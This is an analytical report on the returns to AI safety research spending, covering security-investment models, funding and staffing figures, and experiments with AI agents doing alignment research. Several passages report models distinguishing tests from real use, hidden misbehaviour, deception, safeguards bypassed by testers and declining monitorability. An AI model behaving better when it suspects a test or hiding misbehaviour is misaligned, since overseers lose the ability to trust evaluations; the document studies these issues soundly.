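In the simplest case, each unit of safety knowledge cuts the hazard by the same proportion, as in Gan's model. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and each unit halves it, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years falls from 9.5 percent to 4.9 percent with one unit and 2.5 percent with two.

Independent layers of protection show the same pattern. If a developer runs three independent checks on a model's actions and each misses 20 percent of the dangerous ones, 0.8 percent get past all three. A fourth check would reduce this to 0.16 percent. But the checks may share a weakness. If each still misses 20 percent overall, but 5 percent of dangerous actions get past every check because of that weakness, three checks together miss 5.4 percent, and adding more can't bring this below 5 percent. Research on the shared weakness would then be worth far more than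 a fourth check.

Sometimes the weakest component determines the risk, because an attacker can choose the easiest way in. Suppose four routes into a system would succeed with probabilities of 40, 20, 20 and 10 percent, and $10 million halves the probability for any one of them. The first $10 million, spent on the easiest route, lowers the risk from 40 to 20 percent. Three routes are now at 20 percent, so halving the risk again costs $30 million, and the halving after that costs $40 million. Each $10 million lowers the risk by 20 percentage points at first, then by an average of 3.3 in the second round and 1.25 in the third. If the funder misjudges which route is easiest, the first $10 million doesn't lower the risk at all.

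A safeguard can also fail to protect us until a problem is almost completely solved. The table shows a safeguard that has to stop 1,000 independent attempts, any one of which would cause a catastrophe if it succeeded.

| Share of attempts that get through | Chance of stopping all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero |
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

The safeguard gets ten times better with each row, but in the first two rows it gives almost no protection. Someone who measured single attempts would see steady progress throughout.

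The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found progress of this kind. Its testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The extra hours may put off a casual user, but probably not a determined attacker who needs only one method.

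### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), and the company's net benefit is

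[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

The company should keep spending until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar lowers the probability of a breach, that each lowers it by less than the one before, and that enough money can bring it as close to zero as the company likes. They examine two families of functions that meet these conditions:

- Class I: S = v / (αz + 1)^β
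- Class II: S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is. Suppose L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 per dollar and β is 1. In class I, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, and the second cuts it to a third of its original value. Class II is a version of the constant-proportion form in which the proportion depends on the data's initial vulnerability. The first $100,000 lowers a probability of 50 percent to 25 percent, but one of 90 percent only to 81 percent.

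In class I, the company should always spend at least as much on more vulnerable data as on less vulnerable data. It should spend about $41,000 if v is 50 percent and $100,000 if v is 100 percent. In class II, it should spend nothing if v is below about 12 percent. It should also spend nothing if v is above about 70 percent, because those data are too expensive to protect. A funder of safety research who simply chose the largest risk could make the same mistake as a company that always protected its most vulnerable data first.

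In both classes, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The reason is easiest to see when every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the first dollar lowers the expected loss by x dollars, the best amount to spend, as a share of the original expected loss, is

ln(x) / x

This share is largest when x is e, about 2.72, where it equals 1/e. If the first dollar saves $1 or less, the company should spend nothing. If the first dollar saves $100, spending 4.6 percent of the expected loss removes 99 percent of the risk, and any further spending would cost more than it saved. So the share is small both when protection is very expensive and when it is very cheap.

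The 37 percent limit does not apply directly to AI catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume the company is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. They also assume the company already has some security, so new spending has no fixed costs. Their model counts only the company's own losses. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, describe an extension that includes losses to others. If those losses are more than 1.72 times the company's own, the limit on the best level of spending for society exceeds the company's entire expected loss. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would presumably fall on people outside the company responsible.

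### Functions that break the 37 percent rule

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the rule holds for every function that meets their conditions. In 2006 Kjell Hausken showed that it can fail when returns don't diminish at every level of spending. As Krutilla and colleagues explain, Hausken tried other shapes, including straight lines and S-shaped curves, and found cases where the best amount to spend was more than 37 percent of the expected loss. With some of these functions, spending jumps as vulnerability increases.

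When protection works only above a threshold of spending, it can be worth spending almost as much as the expected loss. Suppose a company's expected loss is $1 million, a $600,000 security system would remove the whole risk, and anything cheaper would achieve nothing. The company should buy the system, which costs 60 percent of the expected loss. It should still buy the system at $990,000, but at $1.01 million it should spend nothing.

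The rule can fail even if returns diminish from the first dollar. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, uses the function

S = v·(1 − z/b)^k

where b is the amount that would remove the risk completely and k sets how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the expected loss and b are both $1 million. If k is 2, the first $500,000 removes 75 percent of the risk, and that is the best amount to spend. Gordon and Loeb's smoothness condition requires k to be above 2, so under their conditions the share can come as close to 50 percent as one likes. Willemson considers part of that condition unnecessary. Without it, k can be close to 1, which makes the function nearly a straight line, and the best share can approach 100 percent.

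In exceptions such as Willemson's function, each dollar removes less risk than the one before but a larger share of the risk that remains. The rule holds when that share never rises, a property called log-convexity, and the constant-proportion form only just meets this condition. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to a wide range of functions. But Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes a real threat. If the last steps towards a complete solution matter most in AI safety, as with the safeguard that must stop 1,000 attempts, the best amount to spend could be well above 37 percent of the expected loss.

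### Do the cheapest measures come first?

*Investing in Cybersecurity* justifies diminishing returns by assuming that people choose the most beneficial measures first. Data on life-saving measures provide a rough test. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

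| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

If society had paid for all these measures, it would not have started with the cheapest and stopped when costs became too high. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham concluded that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save another 60,200 lives a year.

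However, much of the spread comes from measures that nobody adopted. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that regulators had never implemented. In the follow-up study, 79 of the 90 environmental measures never took effect, yet Tengs stated that the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of its 185 measures. The study therefore probably proposed moving some money that nobody was spending.

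Heinzerling's criticism makes the data look more consistent with choosing the cheapest measures first, since regulators often rejected toxin controls because of their cost. It doesn't show that they chose well among the remaining measures. One expensive measure in use, according to a report by the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), is emission controls at phosphorus plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life per decade.

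As with research grants, the effect of this spread on returns depends on how well funders can rank their options. Suppose five safety projects cost $10 million each and would reduce risk by 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 units. A funder who can rank them gets 69 percent of the total benefit from the first $10 million, while one who chooses at random gets 20 percent on average. Safety research has no accepted unit comparable to a year of life saved, so its funders may be closer to choosing at random than health agencies are. If so, they could gain more from better ranking than from a larger budget. In this example, a funder choosing at random with $10 million would get about 3.5 times the expected benefit by ranking perfectly, but only twice the benefit by doubling the budget.

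### Safety work that also advances capability

Safety knowledge can lower risk, but it can also raise risk if it helps developers build stronger models. Suppose a new training method cuts the hazard from a model of given ability by 10 percent, but also makes possible a stronger model that is 12 percent more hazardous than the current one when both are trained with the new method. If developers build the stronger model, the hazard ends up 0.8 percent higher than before the method existed.

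*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that result from safety research. For example, teaching a model more facts can make it more truthful, but also makes it more capable. The paper recommends working on honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) instead. It also recommends that safety researchers report how their work affects both general ability and safety.

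Many safety tests don't separate the two effects. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their rankings on tests that developers use to measure alignment. The correlation was 79 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

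These correlations make a rising score poor evidence of lower risk. A funder who judged alignment research by these scores could therefore pay for greater ability and count it as safety. The correlations don't show that alignment research causes gains in ability, since a model can score well on both tests because its developer used more computing power.

Spillovers probably differ a lot between kinds of safety work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) counts the chance of advancing dangerous capabilities among the factors that make international cooperation riskier in some areas than in others. Paying for work that makes models more useful may also add little, because companies already have a commercial interest in it and might have done it anyway.

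### Riskier use of safer systems

Developers may also respond to better safeguards by taking more risk. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) cites Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. An AI developer could offset better safeguards by releasing a stronger model or letting it act with less supervision.

The size of the offset depends on whether fear of a catastrophe was holding the developer back. Suppose each unit of capability that a developer releases brings one unit of benefit and adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy the benefit and cause a further loss of 50 units. The developer gets the highest expected benefit by releasing 25 units, at a risk of 25 percent. If safety research halves the risk per unit, the best choice becomes 75 units, which increases the developer's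 expected benefit but also raises the total risk to 37.5 percent.

Suppose instead that the strongest model anyone can build has only 20 units of capability. The developer would release it with or without the new research, so the research lowers the risk from 20 to 10 percent. The same research has opposite effects in the two cases, although the developer's goals are the same.

Trammell also describes a case in which safety work backfires because the developer considers a catastrophe worse than having no AI. In 2024, Trammell conjectured that the offset was still weak because safety concerns did little to limit what developers released. It could become strong if later systems offered both enormous benefits and large risks. Safety research might then reduce risk most if it is done before developers become cautious, provided its results still apply to the systems they build later.

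Competition complicates this further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race while sharing the risk of a disaster. The race can continue indefinitely only if the risk is low, so research that made the technology safer could prolong a race that the danger would otherwise have ended. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), even subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

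These results are all theoretical, so they show that an offset is possible but not how large it is. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model of the tradeoff between safety and performance, concludes more modestly that technical safety research alone may not be enough. If developers faced a fixed limit on total risk, for example, better safeguards would let them release more capable systems without exceeding it.

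### Knowledge that goes out of date

Safety knowledge can lose its value when AI systems change. A method for detecting deception in one generation of models may not work on the next, even if the original research was sound. Krutilla and colleagues examine the same problem in information security, treating a company's security as a stock of software, equipment and skills, part of which becomes obsolete each year. The original Gordon–Loeb model is equivalent to assuming that the whole stock becomes obsolete within a single period.

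The table applies their formula to a company that would lose $400,000 a year without protection. It uses the class I function with the same productivity as before and an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year | Best size of the stock | Yearly spending to maintain it | Remaining expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $300,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
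| 50% | $170,000 | $85,000 | $148,000 |
| 100% | $95,000 | $95,000 | $205,000 |

When security becomes obsolete faster, the company should spend more each year to maintain a smaller stock of it, and it still loses more to attacks. Someone reviewing the company's past budgets might conclude that its spending had become less effective, although a new dollar of security protects as well in its first year as it ever did.

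Safety knowledge can go out of date, so the total ever spent on AI safety could be a poor measure of how much useful knowledge the field has now. Suppose researchers add 10 units of knowledge a year and a quarter of the existing stock goes out of date each year. The stock levels off at 40 units. If doubling the budget then doubles research output, the stock rises towards 80 units, but it takes about two and a half years to reach the halfway point of 60.

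Safety knowledge may go out of date faster as AI progress speeds up. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from AISI, found in pre-deployment tests of new models that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If the share of knowledge going out of date each year rose from a quarter to a half, the field in the example would have to double its output to keep its 40 units.

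## What has been measured in AI safety research itself?

Nobody has measured a returns curve for AI safety research. That would take records of what the field spent and what it achieved. Rough spending records exist for charitable funders and governments, but hardly any exist for AI companies. As evidence of what the research achieved, the field has paper counts, a few test results and grantmakers' opinions.

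### Spending by charities, governments and companies

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, a little more than twice its 2024 total. In August 2026 alone it committed another $352 million. Its reported 2025 total of over $1 billion covers all its causes. The table also includes other funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an online summary for grant seekers and grantmakers.

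| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
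| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |

The total rises 3.6-fold, from about $490 million to nearly $1.8 billion. Many of these numbers are best guesses. For example, Longview's 2026 figure is twice what Longview moved in the first half of the year. Most of the rows include policy work as well as technical research, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it through another.

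Funders also commit money before it is spent. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Much of the work these grants pay for is still to come.

Government figures are harder to put on a yearly basis. The British government gave £100 million to the body that became AISI, which now has a budget of about £50 million a year. Canada has announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and Australia A$29.9 million over four. Including other British, American and European programmes, government funding announced up to mid-2026 totals roughly $340 million. Some of this pays for testing companies' models and advising ministers, so it isn't all research.

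No leading AI company seems to publish its total spending on safety research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that their safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, but a headcount leaves out computing power, which may be a large part of the cost. Investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups that sell tools for AI security and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). They expect a profit, and much of that money will pay for sales and product development.

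Giving could soon go far beyond anything in these records. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings. Anthropic completed its listing in November 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs. Safety research will get only part of this money, but $40 billion is more than 20 times the 2026 total, so a curve fitted to past spending would do little to predict what it could buy.

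### Staff

A count from September 2025 found about 620 full-time staff working on technical safety at 68 organisations, up from the same person's estimate of about 300 for 2022. The number of staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work grew faster, from about 100 to about 500. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 grows by 21 percent a year.

The person who made the count used an AI research tool to search for organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites. This misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, as a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley pointed out. The count lists 10 technical staff at that centre, while the member put the number at about 18. The count also leaves out many Chinese groups, but it includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one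 entry and 40 in the other. It includes only 85 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI combined, so the true total for the field is probably well above 620.

Money is now growing much faster than staff. If the number of people rose by another 21 percent in 2026 while giving rose 3.6-fold, giving per person would triple. Coefficient Giving says it encourages its grantees to consider larger budgets for computing power and higher salaries to compete for talent. More computing power may well let each researcher do more, but some of the money for higher salaries will probably raise pay without producing more research, as Goolsbee described. This makes diminishing returns more likely, at least until more people enter the field.

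### Papers

Papers are the easiest output to count. The table's counts come from a search of the preprint server arXiv for phrases specific to AI safety, with each paper counted once.

| Year | Safety papers | Technical staff | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | | |
| 2022 | 427 | about 300 | |
| 2023 | 890 | | |
| 2024 | 2,191 | | $168 million |
| 2025 | 3,813 | about 600 | $351 million |

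Comparing growth in papers with growth in staff or funding doesn't show what the extra staff or money achieved. Much of the work behind the 2025 papers began before the 2025 grants, and many of the authors had no connection with the organisations or the funder in the table. Between 2022 and 2025, staff doubled and papers rose about ninefold, an elasticity of 3.2, which taken at face value would mean steeply rising returns. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's commitments slightly more than doubled and papers rose by 74 percent, an elasticity of 0.75, which would mean diminishing returns.

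The number of papers on a topic can be a very poor guide to how much safety funding it received. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and companies then adopted it to make chatbots useful. A search for papers on this method and related techniques finds 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Most of that growth probably reflects commercial interest. Interpretability papers rose from 69 to 657 over the same period, while the grants traceable to interpretability in one database total only about $1 million. Companies, universities and general safety grants must have paid for nearly all of that work.

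Paper counts also depend on the search terms. Removing the word "interpretability" from the search for that topic cut the number of papers severalfold, because researchers in the rest of machine learning use the word too. A phrase can become fashionable, and people then start to describe their existing work as safety research.

AI has made paper counts even less reliable. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. Its monthly submissions in all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". A doubling of safety papers over the same period would therefore not have indicated unusual progress. Paper counts can also understate progress, because AI companies leave some of their results unpublished. The growth in papers is compatible with either rising or diminishing returns.

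A sudden loss of funding would be more informative if it affected some groups but not others for reasons unrelated to their work. Something like this happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had paid out at least $18.7 million for AI safety that year, and some grantees had to return money. Comparing the fund's grantees with similar groups that relied on other funders would resemble the studies of lucky and unlucky NIH applicants. However, the comparison would include few groups, and some of the grantees may have quickly found new funders.

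Another possible shock is a crash in the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that several large safety funders have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10 percent. A crash would cut safety budgets sharply, but it would probably also slow AI development, so it would be hard to tell how much of any change in risk came from the lost research.

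### Measured effects on safety

A better measure of output would be the reduction in risk, but experts don't agree on how large the risk is, let alone how far research has changed it. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in the field, estimated the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future before 2100. The median was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. A survey like this could not detect a drop of one percentage point from a year's research.

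Tests of individual models are more precise, but they are getting harder to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model judged that it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts and less than 1 percent of real conversations. A safety score could therefore improve because training made the model behave better or because the model got better at spotting tests.

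Scores from different laboratories are often not comparable either. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers do not record the conditions. The charity gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which has written a common format for results. The US government's testing centre has adopted the format. A common format would be a first step towards a series of scores long enough to compare with spending.

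The closest thing to such a series is AISI's measurement of a roughly 40-fold increase in the time its testers needed to get around a model's safety rules, but there is no matching record of what the developer spent. Other results compare one model before and after a change. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, developed training that cut hidden misbehaviour about 30-fold but did not eliminate it. Founders Pledge reports that after the research group FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would help persuade people of violent views, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

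These cases are good evidence that safety research can change how models behave, but not of how returns change with spending, because each has only one level of effort and no published cost. To measure this, a developer would have to give several teams different budgets for the same problem and compare the results. It would also have to use the same model throughout, because a stronger model can be harder to make safe. For example, AISI found that models were becoming harder to monitor in the same years that safety budgets grew fastest. Steeply diminishing returns could explain this, but so could highly productive research on a problem that got harder each year.

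### What grantmakers report about the next grant

Grantmakers see proposals that never become papers, including the ones they reject, so they know things about marginal grants that aren't public. Coefficient Giving says that it still turns down many proposals, "even good ones", and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It says the main limit on its impact is its own staff's time. This suggests that returns have not collapsed at $1 billion a year. But Coefficient Giving has not published ratings that would show whether its weakest grants now are as good as its weakest in 2024.

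Peter Favaloro, who worked on the same organisation's technical safety grants, gave a less encouraging account before the recent expansion. He also described a shortage of grantmakers, but when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Coefficient Giving now tries to create such projects by recruiting founders, particularly from AI companies. If that works, the shortage of projects may be temporary.

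The shortage of grantmakers is ambiguous in the same way. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that itself depends on grants, says "there simply aren't enough grantmakers." In the table of funders, Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $14 million per staff member in 2026, Longview $27 million and the OpenAI Foundation $125 million. Each extra dollar gets less attention than the last if staff numbers stay fixed, but returns might hardly diminish at all if funders hire more staff.

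Funders can also save staff time by making larger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Fortin and Currie's Canadian results give some reason to worry about concentrating money this way, but the researchers they studied already had laboratories and colleagues, whereas a new organisation may need a large sum to hire a full team.

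The strongest case for rising returns comes from Manifund, a platform that lets selected individuals make small grants. In August 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) calculates that the grant, had it been an investment, would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all such grants.

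This calculation measures how much another funder later chose to pay, and the value of the research is still unknown. It also uses a grant already known to have succeeded. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 alone, and the best of several hundred grants will look extraordinary even if the average grant achieves little. The Timaeus grant is therefore evidence that a few early grants can be worth far more than the rest. A heavy-tailed distribution of projects and rising returns in the field would explain that equally well.

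Founders Pledge reports that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of safety and governance organisations each followed the news, decided whether to respond and wrote their own statements. They duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted each other in public. This points to diminishing returns from the duplication effect, although in policy work rather than in the laboratory. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to groups that coordinate about 130 organisations. If that works, it will recover some of the loss at little cost, and returns will diminish more slowly.

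Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, totaling just under $1.2 million. It found urgent funding gaps of $63,000 and $100,000 in a year when larger funders expected to give well over a billion dollars. By the charity's account, the field still had cheap opportunities. A funder that always took the best projects first should have funded these long ago, so the larger funders had either overlooked them or rated them lower than Founders Pledge did.

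A limited supply of researchers affects all these funders. Research fellowships, which train newcomers for a few months, expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical staff counted in 2025. Yet employers report a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise them, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. If funders paid only for more fellowships, the shortage of supervisors would soon limit the benefits, and returns would appear to diminish. But each new supervisor makes several junior researchers more productive, so returns could rise for a time if the field solved the shortage. Current hiring data are consistent with either diminishing or rising returns.

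### What safety leaders would fund

The February 2026 survey also asked attendees whether each risk should get more or less of the field's resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They gave the highest average, +0.78, to the risk that people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Takeover by misaligned AI, the traditional concern of technical safety research, averaged −0.14. People who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned fairly strongly towards less.

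Another question let attendees choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and persuading companies ranked near the top. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. In written memos, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talent rather than money.

These answers are fairly weak evidence of diminishing returns in technical research. They count as evidence because people who know the field would spend the next dollar elsewhere. However, the organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow circle of opinion, and one critic noted that memos in the reading list had argued for more attention to human takeovers. The organisers replied that many attendees probably answered before they read the memos. The question was also unclear. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, where more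 for one area meant less for another, while others may have wanted every area to grow. Even a clear answer would only have ranked the areas, so technical research could have come tenth and still had excellent marginal returns if the other nine were better.

Very few people have said what shape they think the curve has. One participant in an online discussion guessed that returns to AI safety work were logarithmic throughout, with perhaps some increasing returns over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. Another had assumed logarithmic returns in cost-effectiveness estimates, but only up to about $3 billion. The field passed 100 technical staff before 2022, and a single funder committed more than $100 million in 2024. If the first guess is right, any early stage of rising returns is therefore over for the field as a whole. At the rate expected for 2026, funders would spend another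 $3 billion in less than two years.

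## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Safety funders report a shortage of experienced researchers, so a larger budget may raise pay more than it increases research. AI agents, which can write code and run experiments with little supervision, could ease this shortage. A funder can rent more computing power and have twice as many agents at work the next day, without training anyone. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an April 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which an hour of an agent's work cost about $22, including its experiments. At that price, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours, roughly the total that 23 people work in a year.

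An agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's. Agents also need computing power for experiments and people to judge their results. If these don't grow with the number of agents, they will limit research as the supply of researchers does now.

### Agents that did alignment research

Wen and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may face this problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers, from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct training labels.

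Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23 at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000. Two people can't work anywhere near 800 hours in a week, so the efforts were not equal, but the agents' time cost only about $22.50 an hour.

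The agents' methods worked less well on problems further from the original one. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best method scored 0.94 at checking mathematical answers and 0.47 at checking computer code, which was still twice the human result. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, and they tried only one way of getting the model's judgments.

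The experiment also showed the duplication effect. Without assigned research directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. When each started from a different direction, they improved faster and reached a higher final score. Copies of one model may think more alike than the same number of people, so a funder could lose more to duplication by doubling its agents than by doubling its staff, but assigning directions reduces duplication at almost no cost.

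In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a model. Its methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the problem. For deception, the average was 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for proposals from six experienced safety researchers, but Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after a test, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

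These methods transferred better than those of Wen and colleagues. They still worked on safety tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, close to the 72 percent that the released Opus 4.8 closed. Anthropic did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

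Agents could also make returns easier to measure, because a developer can give identical copies 100, 200 and 400 hours on the same problem. The resulting curve would apply only to that problem and that model, and would flatten as the score approached its maximum.

### When more labour stops helping

Suppose research needs two inputs, labour (from people or AI agents) and computing power for experiments. Both start at 1 unit and matter equally, and output also starts at 1. The table shows how output changes if labour grows while computing power stays fixed. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is the percentage by which a team would change the ratio of its inputs if their relative price changed by one percent.

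| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for output is

2 / (1/L + 1/E)

where L is labour and E is experiments. Output can never exceed 2 while E stays at 1, however many agents the funder pays for. After a tenfold increase in labour, one percent more labour adds only 0.09 percent to output, while one percent more experiments adds 0.91 percent. An additional experiment is then worth 3.3 times as much as it was at the start. A funder who looked only at the return on agents would think the field had run out of good ideas, when it had only run short of experiments. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no such ceiling.

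The growth in AI-written code is some evidence of how strict such limits are in practice. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and nothing could replace the other half, they could have used at most twice as much code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The inference assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

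### Forethought's returns parameter

If AI systems do all the research on AI, better AI means more research effort, which leads to still better AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether this loop could keep accelerating software progress with a fixed stock of computer chips. Software here includes algorithms, training methods and data.

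The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done on it. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI research. In Forethought's simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The value of r depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

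| Papers needed for each doubling | r | Months needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 0.63 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 1 | 2 every time |
| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 1.7 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress speeds up in the last row because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Even if progress is slowing, software can improve a lot at first. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold within a year.

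In the idea production function, r is the ratio λ/β. A record of steady growth is enough to estimate this ratio but not λ and β separately, which matters less here than it did for a sudden budget increase. Forethought collected estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
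| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

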